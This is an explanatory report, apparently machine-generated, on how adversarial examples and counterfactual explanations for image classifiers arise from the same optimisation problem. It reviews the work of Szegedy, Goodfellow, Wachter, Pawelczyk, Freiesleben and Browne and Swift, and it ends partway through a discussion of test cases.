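# Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples for image classifiers

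## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, or "glasses" and "no glasses". A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a changed version of the picture that the classifier assigns to another class and that shows a person what the original decision depended on. An adversarial example is a slightly changed picture that the classifier also assigns to another class, although a person would say its class has not changed. The two definitions overlap, and the same optimisation problem can produce both kinds of picture, as Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. An attempt to explain a classifier may therefore produce a picture that explains nothing to the person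 looking at it.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a digital image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 12,288 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, trained a small neural network on photographs of this size from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. The network makes three yes-or-no predictions about each face: whether the person wears glasses, whether they are smiling, and whether they have blond hair. Its predictions about glasses were correct for 97.13% of the test faces.

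Such a network passes the pixel values through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and the last layer produces a score for each class. When the classes are mutually exclusive, as digits are, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, one score is enough, and the logistic function maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a large set of labelled images. Vaeth and colleagues warn that an output of 0.9 may not mean 90% confidence.

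The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's output switches from one class to another. Freiesleben illustrates it with an imaginary loan classifier that has only two inputs, the applicant's salary and number of pets. On a chart of the two, the boundary is a line, and a rejected applicant just below it could cross by earning €1,000 more or buying two more pets. For the faces, the boundary is a surface in 12,288 dimensions, so there are many more directions in which to cross it.

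To find a direction that raises the probability of "glasses", one computes the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixel values, holding the weights fixed. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, showing how the probability changes when that value rises slightly and the others stay the same. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the subject, describes each entry as the local rate of change of the output with respect to one input. Brightening a pixel with a positive entry, or darkening one with a negative entry, raises the probability. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all 12,288 entries in one pass. Because the rates hold only near the current image, a careful search takes a small step, without any reference to frames or lenses, then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the classifier's answer changes.

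### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network label it differently. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was barely visible. The object-recognition network AlexNet labeled every picture in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 of these pictures was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

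The effect of adversarial changes depends on their specific pattern, since much larger random changes do less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including some trained on different data, but the rate varied widely. Among six small digit classifiers, the error rate that one model's adversarial examples caused in another ranged from 2% to 87%.

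Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that changes too small to see can have such an effect because many of them add up. In a purely linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value shifts by the same small amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the score. The total increase is the size of the shift times the average size of a weight times the number of pixel values. Suppose the shift is 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record in the setting Goodfellow and colleagues used, and the average size of a weight is 0.05. Over 12,288 values the score rises by about 4.3, enough to raise a probability of 12% to 91%. Random noise has no comparable effect because its positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel.

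Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. A maxout network trained to classify digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method is fast but does not try to find the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. Researchers still dispute whether linearity is the right explanation for adversarial examples.

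The definition of an adversarial example depends on human judgement. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture and a near-copy that looks identical to the eye, where the network classifies only the original as "panda". Calling the network's answer for the copy wrong requires a true label, meaning the class that competent people would give the image regardless of the classifier's output. The near-copy's true label is clearly "panda", but larger changes to an image make its true label harder to determine.

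### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations were first developed for automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them, in the context of the European Union's data protection law, as a way to explain such decisions to the people affected. In its example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The applicant learns something about why they were rejected, may gain grounds to contest the decision, and has a target for next time. The lender does not have to describe the algorithm's internal workings, which may involve millions of interacting parameters.

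A counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led a system to return one result, and other values that would have led it to return a different result if everything else had stayed constant. Many such explanations are true of any decision. Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal explanation to be the one that changes the values as little as possible. They borrow the idea of a "closest possible world" from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to explain when sentences like "if S had been so, Q would have been so" are true. They add that several different counterfactuals may be more useful to a person than the closest one alone.

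Such a statement describes the system that made the decision, and the system may be wrong about the world. One of their footnotes imagines someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" can be a correct explanation of his belief even if the belief is foolish. This helps anyone checking a classifier, because a good counterfactual can reveal a bad reason for a decision.

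### One face, two changed images

Vaeth and colleagues chose in advance four photographs of faces without glasses, varied in gender, hairstyle, dress and background. They used these to make both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, with "glasses" as the target class, the class that the classifier should assign to the changed images.

The adversarial image was made by changing the photograph's pixels along the gradient until the classifier labelled it "glasses". It still looks like the original photograph, with no glasses on the face. It shows that the classifier's output can change without glasses appearing, but it contains no visible change from which a person could learn what the classifier treats as glasses. Vaeth and colleagues call such images useless as explanations.

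The counterfactual version shows nearly the same face wearing glasses. A viewer can compare the two photographs to see what changed, but the comparison is harder to interpret when something other than the glasses changes too. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, discuss a "blond hair" classifier for the same collection of faces, in which blond hair tends to go with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Some methods produce counterfactuals that change both hair colour and apparent gender. A viewer may suspect that the classifier relies on a shortcut, but cannot tell from that one picture which change affected its output.

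### The data manifold and generators

The number of possible 64-by-64 colour images has almost 30,000 digits, and nearly all of those images look like static. Real photographs occupy a thin region of pixel space called the data manifold, and images outside it are off-manifold. In real photographs, pixels depend heavily on their neighbours. Adding glasses to a face, for example, requires changing hundreds of values together so that the frame runs unbroken over the nose and the lenses match.

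The same problem arises with simple tables of data, where it is easier to see. When Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals to a prediction of law students' grades, race was a variable that could only be 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.3, which no real student could have. Forcing the variable to be 0 or 1 fixed this. There is no such simple rule for images, and Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They warned that a counterfactual has to describe a possible world as well as a close one, and thought more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifications.

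Adversarial examples can lie on or off the data manifold. Freiesleben distinguishes unrealistic inputs, such as an applicant with five million pets, from realistic inputs that are merely absent from the training data, such as an applicant with a salary of €29,000 and four pets. A classifier can be wrong about the second kind too. If a small change to an image produces a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, the new image is an on-manifold adversarial example.

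Nobody can describe the data manifold exactly, so researchers approximate it with a generator, a model trained on many real images to produce similar new ones. Early work on counterfactual images used variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and normalising flows. Bender and colleagues describe a rapid shift to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and to the related flow-matching models. A search among a generator's outputs, instead of among all possible pixel values, is more likely to find a face with glasses than a face with invisible noise.

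### Robust classifiers

Developers can also make the classifier robust, which means training it to keep its answer under small worst-case changes to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by adversarial training. At each step they made new adversarial versions of the training images and gave the network's errors on them the same weight as its errors on the originals. The error rate of their digit classifier on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the experiment, so the gain came from training on worst-case changes.

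The result has limits. When the network still failed, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. The test also used the same single-step attack as the training, whereas *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that attacks with several smaller steps work better. A classifier is robust only up to some size of change and against some kinds of attack. Where the robustness holds, faint noise is no longer enough to turn a bare face into "glasses", and a larger change is needed. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that their network's weights were more localised and easier to interpret after adversarial training, an early hint that robust classifiers might be easier to explain.

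### Closeness, validity and fidelity

Vaeth and colleagues judge a changed image by three properties. Closeness is how little the image differs from the original, under a stated distance measure. Validity is whether the classifier being explained assigns the changed image to the target class. Fidelity is how well the changed image fits the distribution of real images. If the target class is "glasses", a photograph of a different person wearing glasses may score well on validity and fidelity, but it is not close to the original face.

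From here on, "fidelity" means fit to the distribution of real images, as it does for Vaeth and colleagues, and "faithfulness" means how well an explanation reflects what the explained classifier has learned. Much of the literature on explanation uses "fidelity" differently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explainable AI, defines it as how well an explanation agrees with the mechanisms the model used to reach its output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such terms, uses both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures the model's behaviour. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) includes both a plausible change to the image and a strong response from the classifier under "fidelity".

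An experiment with handwritten digits shows why fidelity and faithfulness need separate terms. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple digit classifier and used three methods to turn the same nine into a seven. The classifier gave "seven" a very high probability each time. A search constrained only to stay close to the original left the nine almost unchanged, and a search for high classifier confidence produced what looked like an adversarial example. Only a search through a variational autoencoder gave a much more plausible seven. Altmeyer and colleagues observe that if fidelity means agreement with the classifier's predictions, every valid counterfactual has full fidelity, so all three images would too. In the sense used in this report, the autoencoder's seven has the highest fidelity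 of the three. Its faithfulness is less certain, because some of what makes it look like a seven may come from the autoencoder rather than from what the classifier learned.

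## How one optimisation problem produces both

Wachter and colleagues turned the idea of a closest possible world into a calculation. For an input x, they look for the changed input x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The original input x can be the pixel values of a photograph or one row of a table. The changed version is x′, the classifier's output for it is f(x′), and the desired output is y′, for example a probability of 0.5 for "glasses". The function d gives the distance between x and x′. The squared term is a penalty that is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows with the gap between them. The positive number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the distance.

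Maximising over λ forces x′ to hit the target, because if x′ misses, raising λ makes the total arbitrarily large. The minimum is therefore the x′ with the smallest distance term among those that hit the target. The penalty enforces validity and the distance term enforces closeness, but no term enforces fidelity.

### The search, step by step

As in the gradient search for "glasses", the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The search starts from a random x′ and a modest λ. Each step computes the classifier's output and the gradient of the objective with respect to x′, which is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the penalty and equals 2λ(f(x′) − y′) times the gradient of the output. Stepping against it moves the output closer to y′. The second is the gradient of the distance, and stepping against it moves x′ back towards x. The search steps against the sum and repeats until x′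 settles where the two terms balance. If the output is still too far from y′, the search runs again with a larger λ.

Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and found that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well. With a neural network, the search can end in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggest offering the other results as alternative counterfactuals. They also accepted counterfactuals that came close to the target score. In an experiment on diabetes risk, they asked for a score of 0.5 and printed counterfactuals with scores of 0.51.

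### The adversarial version

Four years earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had written down nearly the same problem in order to find adversarial examples. They wanted the smallest change r for which the classifier assigns x + r to a chosen class l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1. They measured the size of r by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because the exact problem is hard in general, they kept the limits on the pixels and minimised

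c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss measures how badly the classifier's output for x + r fits class l, and c is the weight on the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the remaining step as a search for the value of c that gives the adversarial example closest to x. Szegedy and colleagues note that the procedure would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but is only approximate for neural networks.

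If x′ = x + r, the two objectives differ only in detail. Szegedy and colleagues weight the distance between the inputs and add a classification loss. Wachter and colleagues instead weight the penalty for missing the desired output, which they measure as a squared difference, so a large λ has the same effect as a small c. Freiesleben covers both with a single formula that adds the distance between inputs to a weighted distance between the actual and desired outputs. Neither version includes the true label, and philosophers disagree about what that means for the two concepts.

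### An example with 3,000 faint coordinates

An invented classifier shows which solution the shared objective selects. Its input has 3,001 coordinates, called u and v1 to v3000, and its score is

u + 0.1 · (v1 + v2 + … + v3000)

The class flips when the score reaches 0. Suppose u is the strength of a visible feature, such as a spectacle frame, and each v is a faint departure from the pixel patterns of real photographs. Every v is 0 in a real image, so the data manifold is a line along which only u varies. The original image has u = 2, so its score is 2.

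One way to bring the score to 0 is to remove the frame, which lowers u by 2 and leaves every v unchanged. The result is a realistic image at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the original.

A much shorter path to the boundary runs directly opposite the gradient of the score, which has an entry of 1 for u and 0.1 for each v. Because the score is linear, no path is shorter. The squared length of the gradient is 1² + 3,000 × 0.1² = 31, so moving every coordinate by −2/31 times its gradient entry lowers the score by 2/31 × 31 = 2, which is exactly enough. The frame hardly changes, since u falls by only about 0.065. Each v falls by about 0.0065, and together the v's account for 97% of the drop in the score. The distance is 2/√31, or about 0.36, less than a fifth of the distance to the realistic image.

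With squared Euclidean distance and a target score of 0, the search approaches this point as λ rises:

| λ | Score of x′ | Fall in u | Euclidean distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.049 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.348 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.358 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.359 |

A better optimiser would not help, because the objective has a single minimum here and the search reaches it from any starting point. Limits on pixel values do not help either, because a mid-grey pixel can shift by 0.0065 and stay well between 0 and 1. A test on real photographs would not expose the problem, because all the v's are 0 in real images and so their weights do not affect any score in the test. Nothing in the training images gave a reason to make those weights smaller.

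The small changes add up here as they do in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under Euclidean distance, closeness and validity alone therefore favour many tiny changes that move the image off the manifold. But if d is the sum of the absolute changes, lowering u alone gives a distance of 2, whereas getting the same drop from the v's gives 20, so the minimum is the realistic image. This holds only because u has the largest weight. If a single v had a weight above 1, the minimum would change only that v.

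### Why the objective often works on tables

The same objective often gives usable answers on tables, partly because tables have few columns. Suppose the invented score had only seven v's, making eight columns in total. The squared length of the gradient would be 1.07, and the closest solution would lower u by 1.87, almost the full 2. With 12,287 v's, to match the number of values in a 64-by-64 colour photograph, it would lower u by only 0.016, because thousands of small changes to the v's would together produce nearly all of the required change in the score.

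The columns of a table also have meanings. The diabetes experiment by Wachter and colleagues used eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. In one of its counterfactuals, a woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. A doctor can judge whether that level is plausible and whether it should matter, but nobody can do this for the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben gives this as the reason most work on counterfactual explanations uses tables. Research on adversarial examples concentrates on images, partly because imperceptible changes and true classes are easy to define for them.

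The plain objective needs adjusting even for tabular data. Wachter and colleagues first ran their search on the law students' grades with unweighted squared Euclidean distance. After they forced the race variable to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Those averages vary over a much smaller range than the entrance exam scores, so changing them by a large fraction of their range added little to the distance. Rescaling each column by its spread brought the averages back to between 2.6 and 3.5.

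Wachter and colleagues then switched to the distance they recommend as a first choice. It divides the absolute change in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between its values and their median, and adds up the results. Sums of absolute changes tend to produce sparse solutions, in which most variables stay the same. With this distance, the grade-point averages did not change at all. One student would have had an average predicted grade with an entrance score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. For the diabetes data, they also kept every variable within the range seen in training. People can set such limits because they know what each variable stands for.

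The answers can still be unrealistic because the method treats the columns as independent. For example, it can change a woman's number of pregnancies without changing her age. Adversarial examples also occur in tabular data. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets the loan by declaring two pets she does not own.

### When the two kinds of method coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when counterfactual and adversarial methods return the same point. They compared Wachter's search with Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and with DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to where the boundary would be if the classifier were linear. For the analysis they assumed a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and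 b a constant, and they used Euclidean distance throughout.

Let s be the target score and m the gap s − f(x) that the change has to close. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the weight on the distance, so a weight of μ in their version corresponds to λ = 1/μ in Wachter's. The methods then make these changes to x:

- Wachter's search: m / (μ + ‖w‖²) · w
- C&W, for a score that has to rise: c · w
- DeepFool: −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

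Here ‖w‖² is the squared length of w, and c is the weight on C&W's penalty for missing the target. All three methods change the input by a multiple of w, so they can differ only in how far they move along the same line. As μ approaches 0, Wachter's change becomes m/‖w‖² · w. This equals C&W's change if c = m/‖w‖², and DeepFool's if s = 0, the score at which the probability is 0.5. With m = −2 and ‖w‖² = 31, this limit is the solution at distance 0.36 in the example with 3,000 faint coordinates.

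For settings in which the points do not coincide, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far apart they can be. For Wachter's search and C&W it is

‖ (m/μ) · (I − wwᵀ/(μ + ‖w‖²)) − c·I ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. The bound for DeepFool has −f(x)/‖w‖² in place of c. Pawelczyk and colleagues observe that the bound is smaller when the original score is close to the target, which suggests that the methods agree more for inputs near the decision boundary.

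However, the bound can be very loose. In the linear case, the exact distance is |m/(μ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖. Under the conditions for coincidence, this distance goes to 0, but the bound grows without limit because of its factor 1/μ. For example, with ‖w‖² = 31 again, a score that has to rise by 2, c = 2/31 and μ = 0.01, the two points are about 0.0001 apart, but the bound is over 1,100.

They also compared two methods that search only among the outputs of a generator. C-CHVAE is a counterfactual method that uses a variational autoencoder, and the natural adversarial example attack (NAE) uses a GAN. A generator produces each output from a short list of numbers, called a code, and both methods look for the smallest change to the code that changes the predicted class. If the methods share a generator and an encoder, and every input feature is free to change, their objectives are identical. Their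 results can then differ by at most L · (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two searches cover in the space of codes, and L limits how far the output can move per unit of change in the code.

### The tests on data

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these results on 5,000 artificial two-dimensional points and on three public tables. The Adult table has 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants and decisions about bail, and German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. For each table they trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a small neural network. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%.

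No pair of solutions was further apart than the bounds allow. The proof guarantees this for logistic regression, so only the neural networks, for which the bounds relied on a local linear approximation, tested the theory. Wachter's search and DeepFool gave identical results on the artificial points.

In a more telling test, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared how pairs of methods rank the columns by how much they change them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the three tables and both types of classifier, the average correlation was 0.88 to 0.98 between Wachter's search and the two gradient-based attacks, and 0.90 to 1.00 between C-CHVAE and NAE. The averages were lower, from 0.44 to 0.86, when only one method in the pair used a generator. The rankings therefore depended more on whether a search used a generator than on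 whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

Some of this agreement comes from the set-up. The experiments replaced NAE's usual GAN with the autoencoder that C-CHVAE uses, which nearly meets the conditions under which the two methods are identical. They also replaced Wachter's weighted sum of absolute changes with Euclidean distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their formulas can absorb the column weights, but the original method's answers are sparse because it uses absolute changes. The results therefore show that the objectives coincide under a common distance, but not that the counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues recommend for tabular data look like typical attacks.

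### From tables to images

None of these tests used images, but the algebra holds for any number of inputs. With a linear score and Euclidean distance, the counterfactual search and the attacks coincide under the same conditions for 12,288 pixel values as for eight columns. For a deep network, the formulas are accurate only where the score is nearly linear between x and x′. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found were barely visible, and a linear approximation is more likely to hold over such short distances. Wachter and colleagues wrote that the techniques for computing counterfactuals on deep image networks were already widely used as adversarial attacks.

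The measured correlations are weak evidence about images, since they come from ranking the columns of a credit table rather than thousands of pixels. The bound for generators is even less applicable to images. Pawelczyk and colleagues checked it with linear encoders and decoders, and they estimate L by multiplying the number of nodes per layer by the largest weight and raising the product to the power of the number of layers. For a generator with five layers of 1,000 nodes and a largest weight of 0.1, the estimate is 100⁵, or ten billion, so the bound would allow almost any difference between two images.

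When the two methods produce the same solution, the consequences are worse for images than for tabular data. A shared solution for tabular data may still be a statement about insulin that a doctor can check, but for a photograph it is likely to be faint noise. Image counterfactuals that people can read have generally needed more than the plain objective. For example, Freiesleben reproduces handwritten digits in which a change to the lower-left line separates a five from a six, so a viewer can see what the classifier relied on. Van Looveren and Klaise's method produced these digits, using prototypes of the classes to make the counterfactuals realistic.

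## The dispute over what separates the two

If the same search can return both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example, any difference between them must come from something other than the shared objective. Wachter and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of distance and the realism of the result. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, attribute it to what the changed features mean to people, and Freiesleben attributes it mainly to the true label.

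### "A counterfactual by a different name"

Wachter and colleagues start from DeepFool, which treats an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. They call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They argue that, under the right distance measure, finding the smallest such change is the same task as finding the closest possible world in which the classification differs.

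They then give two reasons why existing adversarial images did not work as explanations. First, the standard attacks used unsuitable distance measures, most of which favour small changes to many variables, whereas a person can follow changes to only a few. Second, they suspect that adversarial images are not quite realistic, and so do not come from a "possible world". They offer this second reason informally and support it with one preliminary study.

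Both reasons concern how people had set up the search. On this view, the same algorithm that produces attacks would produce explanations if a researcher chose a better distance measure and kept the search among real images.

### Possible worlds

The phrase "possible world" comes from philosophical work on sentences such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible world as a way the world could be or could have been. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, summarises the standard account, which goes back to Lewis. On this account, "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true if q holds in all the closest worlds where p holds. How close two worlds are depends on how similar they are, with some similarities counting more than others.

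The sentence "If someone struck the match, it would light" is true because the match lights in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, and in those worlds the room contains oxygen, as it actually does. In more distant worlds the room has no oxygen and the struck match does not light, but those worlds matter only if the speaker adds "in a room without oxygen", which makes the sentence false.

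It is difficult to say which worlds are similar. According to Freiesleben's summary, Lewis held that close worlds preserve the laws of nature, avoid widespread violations and match the actual facts for as long as possible. A difference in one particular fact makes a world only slightly less close. Lewis admitted that the notion remained underspecified and thought that context affects it. For example, if Caesar had been in charge in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on what the speaker holds fixed. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have reached no consensus on how to measure distance between worlds, and they do not choose a measure themselves.

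Lewis's account helps less with images than the borrowed phrase suggests. The sentence "If the pixels had had these values, the classifier would have answered 'glasses'" specifies the whole input, so anyone can check it by running the classifier. It can be true whether the pixels show a bare face with invisible noise or a face with frames. Closeness matters only afterwards, in choosing which of many true sentences to show to a person.

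The account does not rule out the noisy photograph either, because someone can create the file without breaking any law of nature. Philosophers use narrower ranges of possible worlds for particular purposes, and Wachter and colleagues need one limited to pictures that could plausibly have come from the same source as the real photographs. This fidelity requirement has to come from data about real images.

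### Browne and Swift: the meaning of the features

Browne and Swift agree that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, but reject both of Wachter's reasons why they differ in practice. In their view, using a different distance changes which image comes out but not what kind of method it is. They use the term "explanatory divide" for the remaining puzzle of why the same computation seems to explain decisions to anyone in one setting and to expose baffling errors in another.

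Browne and Swift object to the distance criterion by citing an attack by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel. Browne and Swift report that this was enough in most cases to move an image into at least one wrong class. It is the sparsest possible change, and a viewer can see it, but the result is still plainly adversarial. They accept that sparse changes are preferable in an explanation, but conclude that sparsity is not sufficient. Wachter and colleagues had already cited this attack in a footnote to their complaint about distances.

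Browne and Swift argue against the "possible world" criterion by pointing out that people already live among manipulated images, so such images are possible. Some adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance, but an attacker can add it deliberately, so researchers have to expect it.

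Each objection works against one criterion used alone, but Wachter and colleagues wanted both. A single out-of-place pixel is a sparse change but may not look like part of a real photograph, and printed noise exists in the world but covers the whole image. A counterexample to the combined criteria would have to be an adversarial image that is realistic and differs from the original in only a few respects.

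Browne and Swift's own answer is semantics, by which they mean the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Income means something to the person who receives the explanation, unlike the redness of one pixel. A counterfactual that names race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision is still an explanation, although it also gives a reason to disregard the decision. What people consider relevant in a picture is scattered across pixel space, and Browne and Swift argue that searching for sparse or dense pixel changes will not find it.

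They would therefore prefer to change a network's hidden units, if researchers could work out what those units represent. In their invented example, the classifier would have labelled a "building" as a "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Researchers had found one unit that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars, and some had no discernible meaning.

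The loan example counts against this view because it shows that an attack can change features everyone understands. *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, presents "If you had two more pets, your loan application would have been granted" as both a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example.

Freiesleben adds two arguments. The first is that if meaningful inputs were the whole difference, researchers who attack tabular classifiers could use counterfactual methods, but some have developed new methods that target columns experts consider irrelevant. This is weak evidence, because researchers may develop a new method for many reasons. The second is that some methods produce apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any higher-level concepts from the network. Browne and Swift could answer that a pair of frames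 means something to a viewer even though none of its pixels does. They could then keep their position, but it would have to be about the meaning of the whole change, and whether the inputs are pixels or columns would no longer settle the matter.

### Freiesleben: the true label and maximal closeness

Freiesleben thinks earlier writers were wrong to treat the optimisation problem as a definition. In the published version of his paper, he compares the two concepts to the maxima and minima of a smooth function. A search for points where the slope is zero finds both, even though maxima and minima are different things.

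Freiesleben also holds that a definition should not depend on what the user intends. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, names intent as one difference, since adversarial examples are meant to fool a model and counterfactuals are meant to explain its prediction. But an applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the lender, and an attacker may want a realistic image because it is harder to detect.

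His own definitions take a fixed classifier f, an original input x and a distance d:

- An alternative is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative with d(x′, x) < ε, for some chosen ε > 0.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- A misclassified input is one whose class under f differs from its true label.
- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that is also misclassified.

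In Freiesleben's scheme, counterfactuals and adversarials are points in the input space. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial. The scheme therefore also includes human understanding, which Browne and Swift made the dividing line, as a condition on how a counterfactual is presented.

The misclassification condition reflects the purpose of an attack. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads addresses automatically and pays the sender €5 whenever it sends a letter to the wrong place. An attacker can profit from a zero surrounded by stray dots that the classifier reads as a five, but not from a five that it reads correctly. A counterfactual doesn't have to be misclassified, and is often more useful when the classifier labels it correctly.

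#### The perfect classifier

To show that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that returns the true label for every input that has one. A picture of a three still has counterfactuals under this classifier, such as a similar-looking picture of a nine. But it has no adversarial examples, because the classifier never misclassifies an input that has a true label.

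The conclusion follows only if an adversarial example has to be misclassified. Wachter and colleagues attribute to DeepFool a definition that requires only the smallest change that alters the class. The change from the three to the nine meets that definition, so the perfect classifier also has adversarial perturbations. Freiesleben would have to reply that nobody would call a correctly classified nine an adversarial example, since it gives no means of attack. This appeal to usage is a good reason to adopt his definition, but the thought experiment does not prove it independently.

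The example also makes counterfactuals look easier to interpret than they may be, even for a perfect classifier. Some shapes between clear threes and clear nines have no agreed label, so the perfect classifier may give them any label. The closest input in another class may be one of these shapes rather than a recognisable nine. The argument still holds, because a shape with no true label is not an adversarial example.

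#### Why a counterfactual has to be the closest

Freiesleben's second condition, that the change be as small as possible, comes from the link between counterfactuals and causes. Suppose a rejected loan applicant is correctly told that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and been male, although the higher salary alone would have been enough. This wrongly suggests that her gender made a difference. Requiring the smallest change removes gender from the explanation. An attacker doesn't need the smallest change and may even prefer a larger one, because adversarial examples further beyond the decision boundary tend to work on more models.

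Freiesleben calls this a minor distinction, but it has large consequences for images. In the invented classifier with 3,000 faint coordinates, the counterfactual is the off-manifold point at distance 0.36, while the realistic image at distance 2, with the frame removed, is only an alternative. Similarly, under a pixel distance, a bare face with invisible noise is a better candidate for the counterfactual than the same face with glasses. Freiesleben accepts that a more distant alternative may still be a relevant explanation. He places it in a broader category, contrastive explanations, which present any alternative in an understandable way in contrast to the original. Many images that researchers call counterfactual explanations would belong in this category.

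Freiesleben states that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does. This holds for digital images, because there are finitely many of them, but it can fail for continuous inputs, where there may be no closest alternative. For example, if the class changes only when a score is strictly greater than 0, then for any alternative there is another slightly closer to x.

### Four test cases

None of the three papers works through all of the following cases, so the verdicts come from applying each position's criteria.

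#### Invisible noise

Adding faint noise to a photograph of a face without glasses can make a classifier label it "glasses". The altered image is an adversarial example under all three positions. For Wachter and colleagues, the change is spread over too many pixels and the image probably lies outside the space of real ones. For Browne and Swift, the changes mean nothing to a viewer. For Freiesleben, the true label is still "no glasses", so the classifier is wrong. If no closer image is labeled "glasses", the altered image is also a counterfactual in his sense, though hardly a counterfactual explanation, since a person cannot understand it.

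Freiesleben's verdict is open to doubt because he allows that an unrealistic input may have no true label. If the noise takes the photograph off the data manifold, one could argue that the noisy face has no true label and so is neither misclassified nor an adversarial example. He can avoid this conclusion because he thinks most such nearby inputs are realistic and merely absent from the training data. Yet he also writes that misclassified inputs are often easier to find at the edges of the manifold or slightly outside it.

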